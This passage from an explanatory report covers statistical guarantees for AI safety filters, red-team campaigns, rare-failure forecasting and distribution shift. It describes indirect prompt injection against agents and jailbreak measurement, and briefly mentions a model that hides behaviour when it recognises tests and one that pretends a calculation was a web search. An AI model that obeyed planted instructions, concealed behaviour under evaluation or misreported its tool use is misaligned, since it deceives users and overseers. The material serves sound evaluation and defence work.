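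A method with 90% coverage on average can usually work but fail completely for some training sets. Full conformal prediction, which avoids holding data back by retraining the model for every candidate answer, has the same average guarantee as the split method. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a scoring rule for which, with enough data and α = 0.1, close to 10% of training sets lead to prediction sets that miss every future answer. The rule is contrived, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better.

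### Coverage for groups and individuals

Average coverage, like an average failure rate, can look good even when one group has poor coverage. If 90% of requests are in English and have 95% coverage, the other 10% could have only 45% coverage and the overall figure would still be 90%.

Average coverage is almost useless for judging the filter. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a program that always returns the set {harmless} has 99.9% coverage but misses every dangerous request.

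The company can fix this by calibrating each label separately. To decide whether "dangerous" belongs in a request's set, it compares the request's score for that label only with the scores of requests known to be dangerous. The promise then applies to dangerous requests specifically. But to promise that "dangerous" is in the set for 99.9% of dangerous requests, the company needs at least 999 labelled dangerous examples. With fewer, it has to include "dangerous" in every set, even for harmless requests.

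Separate calibration works for languages, age groups or any other groups chosen in advance, as long as each has enough examples. But twenty yes-or-no facts about a user define more than a million groups, and even a 90% guarantee needs at least nine examples from each to be useful.

The smallest possible group is a single individual. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if individuals differ in some continuous measurement and nothing is assumed about the data, no method can give useful sets with 90% coverage for every individual. The right answer might be completely different at one exact value of the measurement, such as a blood pressure of 127.3194. A sample would almost never include that value, so the data can't rule this out. To guarantee 90% coverage anyway, the method has to include any given answer, however strange, at least 90% of the time. If the answers are numbers, the set has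 infinite length at least 90% of the time.

A method with this property gives useless prediction sets even when the data are well behaved, because it cannot detect that they are. A guarantee "for each patient" therefore either relies on an assumption, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes, or holds only on average across patients.

### Conformal methods for language models

A language model can word a correct answer in too many ways to list, so researchers have developed several variants of the method.

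One method is to delete doubtful claims. As *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains, Mohri and Hashimoto split an answer into claims and remove those with low confidence, using a threshold calibrated on answers that people or programs have checked. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a version of this to questions that require facts from several documents. The guarantee is that every claim left in the answer is supported, with a target probability of 90% or 95%.

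Deleting all the claims would also satisfy that guarantee, so a buyer needs to know how much text survives. The test used only 60 questions, and splitting them in 100 different ways doesn't enlarge the sample. Even with 59 of the 60 used for calibration, coverage at the 90% target would have a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points. Treating claims separately suits a biography better than a mathematical argument, where removing one step can leave later steps without support. A later method handles this by tracking which claims depend on which, but it assumes that somebody knows the true dependencies.

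*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to save computing time during training. In the standard method, GRPO, a model writes a fixed number of answers to each problem and learns from those that score better than the rest. Fixing the number wastes computing time on easy problems. For problems with a definite answer, C-GRPO lists the model's answers from most to least common and uses calibration problems to determine how far down the list a set must go to include the right answer. If that set contains only one answer, the model stops; otherwise it writes more. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, C-GRPO cut the number of answers by 49–70% with no loss of accuracy.

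The savings are impressive, but the guarantee is weak for much of the training. The permitted error rate falls as the model solves more problems. When the model solves about 40% of them, the permitted rate is about 65%, so the set is only guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 35% of the time. When it solves 90%, the permitted rate is about 15%. The reported runs used the same calibration problems to set both the permitted error rate and the thresholds, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those runs. Fayyazi and colleagues recommend using separate sets of problems, and found that doing so changed the number of answers for fewer than 4% of prompts.

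### Answering only when the error rate is certified

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, which is how often the prediction set contains the right answer. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIFT-JEV* that this does not guarantee the error rate among the cases answered when a system acts only on single-member sets. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests get a single category, of which 10 are wrong, and the other 40 get large sets that all contain the right answer. Coverage is 90%, but 17% of the single answers are wrong.

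Selective prediction limits the error rate among the answers given. Each case gets a score for how trustworthy the prediction appears, and the system answers only when the score is above a threshold. In *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the user sets a target, for example that at least 90% of the answers given must be right. The supplier takes a fresh labelled sample and starts from a strict threshold. If the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate above that threshold is at most 10%, the supplier tries a slightly looser threshold. The search stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the system never answers.

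Because the supplier stops at the first failure, it can test many thresholds without dividing the permitted error probability among them. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes its test, and that test alone keeps the chance of this within the permitted error probability. The supplier must still divide the error probability if it wants separate guarantees for several groups, such as different tools or types of patient.

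Priye and colleagues mostly study a different problem, that a good system may fail to get a certificate. With one group and 95% confidence, 29 answers without an error are enough to certify 90% accuracy. But a system that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of answering all 29 cases correctly. For an 80% chance of a certificate, the supplier of such a system needs 179 answered cases. With 50 groups, the supplier needs 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%, close to the permitted 10%.

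They tested the method on four systems, using certification and test cases from the same source. The table gives the average share of cases that each system was allowed to answer. (Papers on selective prediction call this share "coverage", which is a different use of the word.)

| System | Accuracy if it always answers | 80% target, one guarantee | 80% target, one per group | 90% target, one guarantee | 90% target, one per group |
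|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by a language model (4 groups) | 83% | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation (5 groups) | 89% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesion images (7 groups) | 86% | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendations (18 groups) | 76% | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% |

These results depend on the amount of data and the quality of the ranking as well as on accuracy. The lesion classifier is only slightly less accurate than the comment moderator, but at the 90% target it could answer about half of its cases, while the moderator could answer nearly all. In simulations where the score couldn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, planning the groups more cleverly gained almost nothing.

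The moderation certificate also has a narrow scope. It covers only comments that the system proposes to block, so it limits wrongful blocks but not the toxic comments that get through. The company's filter would need a limit on what it wrongly lets through.

A supplier can get more certificates by merging groups, and Priye and colleagues looked for the best way to merge them. In simulations, a planner given the true error rates increased the share of cases answered by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with giving each merged group a similar amount of data. With estimated error rates, the gain was only 0.5 points. Using separate data to choose among several groupings raised the gain to 6 points, although the median gain was close to zero.

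Merging groups can also make a certificate meaningless. A guarantee for "billing questions and medical emergencies" may hold even if the system performs poorly on the emergencies. In one set of requests to conversational assistants, the share of requests answered fell by 17–25 percentage points when merges across 18 subject areas were forbidden. Even the better planning methods could then certify answers in fewer than six of the 18 areas, on average. A buyer should therefore ask who chose the groups and which ones the system never answers.

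### The radius of a smoothed classifier

Conformal and selective guarantees offer little protection against an attacker who chooses the case, whereas randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee around each input. If there are two classes and the base classifier, which labels the noisy copies, gives the winning label with probability p under noise of spread σ, the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues becomes

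R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the base classifier gives the losing label to 1% of that cloud. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it. The attack works best if the 1% lies where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of new density to old rises steadily in the direction of the move, so in the worst case the base classifier gives the losing label to everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Since 1% of the original cloud lies beyond this boundary, it is 2.326 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 1.16.

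If the attacker moves the image by less than 1.16, the centre of the cloud stays on the near side of the boundary, along with more than half of the cloud, so the original label still wins. After a move of 0.5, that label has at least 91% of the vote. At 1.16, the vote may be tied.

This reasoning covers every change smaller than R and requires knowing only the value of p for the base classifier, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier. Because the procedure uses a lower confidence limit for p, the radius grows slowly with the number of copies sampled. If σ is 0.5 and every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies certify a radius of 1.23 with 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 copies certify 1.91.

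The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may change its answer after a tiny alteration, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save time has no guarantee. A company that deploys the smoothed classifier will probably use fewer copies than it used for certification. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius. A certified answer may also be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the answer stays the same within the radius.

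More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In those early experiments, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Researchers have since found a way to reduce this loss of accuracy. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the best results come from cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it, using a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Ready-made diffusion models work well for this.

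Recent research has also made certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a simplified, locally linear version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a substitute network to predict the result of the vote in a single pass, replacing up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier. The share of images that are correctly classified and certified stays within 0.84 percentage points of the share with sampling. After about 100,000 predictions, the substitute has saved as much computation as its training required.

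But the faster method gives a different guarantee. The substitute may overestimate p, so Park and colleagues use split conformal prediction to calculate a safety margin. The confidence level is then an average over images from the same source as the calibration images, whereas the original certificate holds for any image, whoever chose it. The new certificate also still guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's vote would be the same throughout the radius. The substitute could give a different answer for an altered image.

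### Smoothing text

As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not numbers that can be shifted slightly. *CertMoE* (2026) instead hides a random selection of tokens, classifies what remains and takes a vote over many selections. The radius is then measured in changed tokens.

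Suppose a request has 20 tokens and each vote uses a selection of five. If an attacker replaces two tokens, 55% of the selections contain neither, so at most 45% of the votes can change. A label that starts with 99% of the vote therefore keeps at least 54% and still wins. With three replacements, up to 60% of the votes could change, so the certified radius is two.

The certificate covers replacements anywhere in the request, using any token in the vocabulary, so it is much broader than one limited to a list of synonyms. But it doesn't cover inserted words or a complete rewording. Some replacements within the radius should also change the label. Replacing two words can turn a question about baking bread into one about building a bomb, and a filter certified to give both the same label must get one of them wrong.

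## Searching for failures, and reading a search that finds none

Somebody has to try complete rewordings to find out whether they can get past a smoothed text filter. Red-team testers can do this without fixing a region of inputs or a source of cases in advance, so they can find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to specify. But the value of their result depends on how they searched.

### How a red-team campaign works

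*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by sending email or editing code. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes.

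| Element | What a reader needs to know | The competition's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who attacks, and what do they want? | An outsider who controls part of one email, file or web page and wants a particular harmful action, usually without the user noticing |
| Access | What can the attacker see? | The conversation so far and the exact target action, but not the full definitions of the agent's tools |
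| Budget | How much effort went in? | 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates |
| Search method | How do testers choose what to try? | Participants write attacks, see the agent's response and try again |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success? | In most scenarios, a program checks the action and a language model checks that the agent's reply conceals it |
| Stopping rule | When does the search end? | On a fixed date |
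| Record | What can others inspect? | Government institutes in the UK and US get the full data; the public gets a small part |

The participants made 8,648 successful attacks, with at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because a real outsider would rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same access could succeed more often. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants had not run out of attacks when it ended.

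Poor records can hide the fact that a search never took place. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) examined a prompt-injection benchmark whose software saved only overall percentages. By comparing the code with the data, Shaw found that 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, although the software had counted each of them as a trial.

### What one failure proves

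A failure that others can replay, such as the three misses in the company's search report, proves that the system can fail, even if many later tests find no failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". A campaign that finds no failure proves much less, because the system may never fail or the testers may have missed its failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially if the red team had limited access or resources.

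Testers first have to confirm that a reported failure is real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Scoring programs that look for such phrases flag about 90% of real successes, but also about 30% of harmless answers. If 1% of attempts really succeed, the share of flagged answers that are real successes is

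0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 2.9%.

About 97 of every 100 alarms are therefore false. Testers can still prove that a failure is possible by checking alarms by hand until they find a real one, but they can't use the number of alarms as a count of failures.

An attack that worked on a chatbot may fail when replayed, because the chatbot's answers vary. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that some failed even against the model on which they had originally worked. A complete log of the original attempt is therefore important evidence.

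### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, shows how to calculate the value of a clean result. Suppose a buyer is deciding between two hypotheses. If the system is unsafe, each attempt elicits harm with probability q₁. If it is acceptably safe, the probability is q₀. When n independent attempts all fail to elicit harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

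To update the odds that the system is unsafe, the buyer multiplies them by Λ. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a value near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur also measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds.

If a system produces no harm on a fixed list of 299 prompts, the calculation behind the rule of three excludes a 1% harm rate at the 5% level. How much this result lowers the odds of the unsafe hypothesis depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a system that never fails, Λ is just under 0.05, and the odds fall by a factor of 20. If the alternative is a system that fails on 0.5% of prompts, the odds fall by a factor of only 4.5, because that system would also often fail at least once in 299 prompts.

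Kaur mostly uses this harder comparison, in which the safe system fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Clean prompts needed to exclude this rate at the 5% level | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
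| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a popular list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but almost none against a rate of 1 in 10,000. In the second case Λ is 0.974, so a buyer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system was unsafe should lower that to 49.3%.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, a buyer who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe needs to cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, but more than 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an example of a practical limit. Even if all of them are clean, they can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur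 doesn't say which harms are that rare, but a developer who suspects that a particular harm is will need other evidence.

Under the formula, an unsuccessful attempt can count for more when the attempt is a whole campaign by a skilled team, whose chance of breaking an unsafe system may be far higher than that of any single prompt. Suppose a team would break an unsafe system with probability 0.9 and an acceptable one with probability 0.1. If one campaign finds nothing, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A buyer who started from even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%. It would take about 4,400 unsuccessful prompts to provide as much evidence if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting harm from the unsafe system and half that chance with the acceptable one.

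If q₁ and q₀ are equal, however, Λ is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence. This could happen if the scoring rule counts trivial lapses, so that the team "breaks" nearly every system it tests. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign by the more discriminating team. A team's high success rate is therefore little reason to trust its clean results unless it also reports how rarely it breaks good systems. Kaur made up these values to illustrate the formula.

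By the same reasoning, finding a failure can be evidence for a lower harm rate. Suppose 520 prompts produce exactly one harmful answer. On average, a system with a 1% harm rate would produce about five, and a system with a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single failure proves that the system can do harm, but it is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure is evidence for the higher rate, where it is about 1.5 times as likely.

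### Eight test suites, and trials that are not independent

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to exclude a harm rate of 1%. None has enough to exclude a rate of 0.1%, because the largest has 2,100 prompts. Showing that a new model is better than an old one is harder still. If the new model halves a 1% harm rate, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement, with AdvBench at 23%. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

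Kaur calculated the audit's results from the size of each suite and an assumed harm rate, without running the suites on any model. The smallest and largest suites also measure something other than harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless questions that measure how often a model refuses unnecessarily, and SafetyBench's 2,100 are multiple-choice questions. So the audit shows how much evidence a suite of a given size could provide, but not how good each suite is.

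The calculation also assumes independent trials. Authors often write many prompts from one template, which causes the same problem as near-copies in a sample of user requests. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. A system with a 1% harm rate would then have roughly a 21% chance of a clean result, instead of 0.5%. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation statistically when it matters.

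It is easier to count the wrong unit as a trial in a skilled search. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first tester tried. Even then, five teams that all learned from the same published attacks may all overlook the same weakness. In the worst case, five clean campaigns that would each provide 3.17 bits alone provide only 3.17 bits together, not 15.85.

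### Planted failures

To use the formula, a buyer needs to know q₁, the chance that the team finds a failure when there is one. It is measured by giving the team systems with known failures. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s by adding bugs to a program and counting how many the testers find. Researchers can do the same with AI models, including in audits for hidden objectives. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests find the failures in them.

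In an invented example, the company makes 20 copies of its filter, each with a different planted weakness, and a red team that doesn't know about the weaknesses finds 18 of them. The estimate of q₁ is 90%, but with only 20 copies the 95% lower limit is 72%. The company also gives the team 20 filters it has good reason to consider acceptable, and the team reports a serious failure in two. The estimate of q₀ is 10%, with an upper limit of 28%. With the cautious limits, a clean campaign provides about 1.3 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and cuts the odds by a factor of 2.5 instead of nine.

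Planted failures can also reveal a broken test. If Shaw's benchmark had included an agent built to obey every attack, that agent would still not have obeyed the 39 attacks it never received.

The result depends heavily on which failures are planted. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers whose AI agents build proof-checking software planted 61 defects, in six classes, to test their safeguards. The safeguards stopped 47, or 77%. But 39 of the 61 were of one class that the safeguards always caught, while all seven planted tests that could never fail got through. After the researchers improved the safeguards, none of the planted defects got through. They would need new defects to measure the improvement fairly, just as the company needs a new sample after repairing its filter.

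Even a fair measurement applies only to failures like the planted ones. Real weaknesses may be harder to find, particularly if the developers plant failures they already know how to look for. A model that recognises tests and hides its behaviour would also make the measured q₁ too high.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate failures at the larger scale, even when the test found none. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

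The method relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. If only one prompt in n has a probability of harm above p, then −ln p often shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability of harm above 0.03% (−ln p = 8), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.8% (−ln p = 4). Because −ln p halved, the method forecasts that it will halve again for one prompt in 10,000 (−ln p = 2, a probability of 14%) and again for one in 100,000 (−ln p = 1, a probability of 37%). So even when the worst of 1,000 test prompts nearly always gets a safe answer, the method can forecast that some user will find a prompt that produces harm more than a third of the time.

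Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in each test and checked the forecasts against larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models in their main misuse experiment, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

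A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, since 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they didn't count the same information in other words. The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a test with one answer per prompt can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only the model's single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful one. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% got at least one. Rephrasing a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The 74% figure depends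 heavily on the accuracy of the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines a search with a probability estimate. The researchers draw random prompts, keep those with the worst responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, prompts that survive three rounds represent about one in a thousand of the original distribution. The researchers could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations, without access to the model's internals. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, which don't resemble users' messages, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates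 in actual use.

Forecasts about actual use are harder to check, because someone has to compare them with what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports this comparison for several GPT-5 models. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply and counted failures of 20 kinds. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

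Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have discovered this behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, which is some evidence that the audit works, though only for one fairly common failure. The method isn't suited to very rare failures, because a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one that occurs once in ten million.

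OpenAI keeps an adversarial test, a collection of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a failure changed by at least half between releases, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time for the same kinds of failure. Prompts that testers chose because they cause trouble can expose weaknesses without showing how often ordinary users will encounter them.

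### Why success rates are hard to compare

A red team's attack success rate depends on the system and on every choice in the campaign, including the denominator. In the prompt-injection competition, participants could try an attack several times and submit only the attempts they wanted judged, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The selection of attacks also affects the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 8.5% in the competition, but 45% when Dziemian and colleagues tested it on a selection of attacks that had already worked against at least one model.

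The number of tries can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The testers had generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and only one with the second. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't establish which method is better. The researchers also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

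Testers may also disagree about what harm is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Eight automated judges then scored the same answers from two models, 520 from each, after the same attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
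|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A tester using the HarmBench classifier might conclude that Llama-3 was safer, while one using OpenAI Moderation might conclude the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and reviews. OpenAI Moderation counted dozens of Llama-3's refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels show little difference between the models, though they came from one annotator and so aren't a perfect standard either.

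Large differences in success rate are more likely to remain when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, and all eight judges gave it a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher.

Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss harmful answers from the first system and flag harmless ones from the second. Shaw found a cruder fault in the benchmark with the undelivered attacks. Its software counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. In new runs with all the attacks delivered, this rule gave a success rate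 of 21.7%, while checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%.

Comparisons within one campaign are safer, since the systems face the same scenarios and judges. The prompt-injection competition also hid the models' names, and most models had a similar number of attackers. But participants still chose where to focus their effort and could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform. Its organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after attackers had practised on other models for weeks, and warned that this might have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

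A supplier who wants to show that a new version is safer should therefore test both versions with the same requests, the same number of tries and a judge that people have checked for errors on each version's answers. The test also has to be large enough. Shaw calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35% requires 62 attacks on each version, but the benchmark had only 43.

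## Checking whether a result still holds when conditions change

A supplier who tests two versions of a filter on the same requests learns which did better on those requests. The buyer will use the better version next month on new requests, perhaps with different settings. Whether the test result still holds depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example for the company's filter | Usual name |
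|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | More of the requests are in Spanish. | Covariate shift |
| The mix of right answers | Dangerous requests rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. | Label shift |
| The relation between inputs and right answers | Someone finds a way to make poison from a common cleaning product, so requests to buy it in bulk become dangerous. | Concept shift |
| The system or its context | The company compresses the filter to save memory, or starts showing it the earlier conversation. | No settled name |

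In covariate shift, each request keeps its label, and only how often each request occurs changes. In label shift, the proportions of dangerous and harmless requests change, but requests of each kind look the same as before. Real changes often combine the two.

A change in conditions can make one claim about a filter false while another stays true. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If dangerous requests rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the miss rate stays at 0.1% because it is measured only on dangerous requests. But the share of flagged requests that are dangerous rises from 9% to 50%. A company that then promised "half of what we flag is dangerous" would break its promise if dangerous requests fell back to one in 1,000, even though the filter hadn't changed.

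### Proofs, and inputs outside the region

A proof that the filter flags everything in region S applies to each request in S separately, so it holds however often people send any of them. If every dangerous request next month were the hardest rewording in S, the filter would still flag them all. A statistical bound isn't guaranteed to hold after that kind of change in what people send.

What can change is the share of dangerous requests that fall in S. In the worst case, the filter misses everything outside S, so

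P(miss) ≤ P(miss inside S) + P(outside S).

Suppose that at most 0.1% of dangerous requests fall outside S, far fewer than a real synonym list would leave out. The miss rate is then at most 0 + 0.1% = 0.1%. If people change how they write and 5% fall outside, the limit rises to 5%, even though the filter and the proof haven't changed. The true miss rate could still be 0.1% if the filter happens to flag 98% of the requests outside S, but the company would need other evidence to show this.

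The 0.1% is a statistical claim. To support it with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,000 random dangerous requests, all of them inside S. Any claim about how often the system will fail in use is therefore statistical, even with a proof, and the rate depends on where the requests come from. The share outside S can be large. The box that Kezins and colleagues drew for the Llama filter held 23 of 100 new harmful prompts, so a proof covering the whole box would have shown only that the filter misses at most about 77% of prompts like those.

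For some systems, a program can check whether each input is in the region the proof covers without knowing the correct output. A collision-avoidance network takes in distances, angles and speeds, so the program can detect a reading outside the proved range with a few comparisons and hand control to a simpler backup. This doesn't work for the company's filter, because region S contains only dangerous requests. Every harmless request is outside S too, so being outside it doesn't indicate a problem.

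Changes to the system are easier to handle. If the company compresses the filter, the old proof covers only the original network, but a verifier can check the compressed one without new data. A change in what counts as dangerous requires a new specification, just as a storm that the water tank's world model doesn't cover requires a new model.

### Adding the distance between old and new conditions

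A statistical bound on the failure rate holds for the source of the sample. To carry it over to another source, we need a measure of how much the two differ. Let P be the old distribution of cases and Q the new one, where a case is an input together with its right answer. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases:

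TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

Now let F be the set of cases on which the system fails. The old failure rate is P(F) and the new one is Q(F), so

Q(F) = P(F) + (Q(F) − P(F)) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

The last step works because F is one of the sets covered by the maximum. If a sample shows with 95% confidence that the old rate is at most ε, the new rate is at most ε + TV(P, Q) with the same confidence.

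Suppose 90% of dangerous requests used to be in English and 10% in Spanish, and the split is now 80% to 20%, but nothing else has changed. The distance is 10%, so the limit on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 10.1%. That limit is far too cautious, because Spanish requests have become twice as common and English ones slightly rarer, so the miss rate can at most double, to 0.2%. In general, if no case has become more than w times as common, the failure rate is at most w times the old one.

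The larger limit is realistic when the new requests are of a kind that the old source didn't contain. If 10% of requests are now in a new language, and the filter misses all of that 10%, the miss rate is 10.09%.

Small distances therefore matter a great deal to anyone claiming a very low failure rate, but they are hard to measure. Nearly every request is unique, so two samples will share almost no requests even if they come from the same source. Without further assumptions, the company can show that two sources differ but not that they are close. A supplier who claims that new conditions are "similar" is in effect claiming that TV is small, and a buyer can ask what supports that claim.

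The same reasoning applies to conformal prediction, which returns sets of possible answers. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) notes that earlier researchers showed coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. That distance can be much smaller than the distance between the input distributions, because many changes to an input don't affect the score of the right answer.

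### Reweighting the old data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the company can adjust its old results. It gives each old request x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x now) / (probability of x before)

and calculates a weighted failure rate. Suppose the filter misses 0.05% of dangerous requests in English and 0.55% in Spanish, which gives 0.1% with the old split. In the new split, an English request has a weight of 8/9 and a Spanish one a weight of 2, so the new rate is

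0.9 × (8/9) × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2 × 0.55% = 0.15%.

Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights when it sets the threshold.

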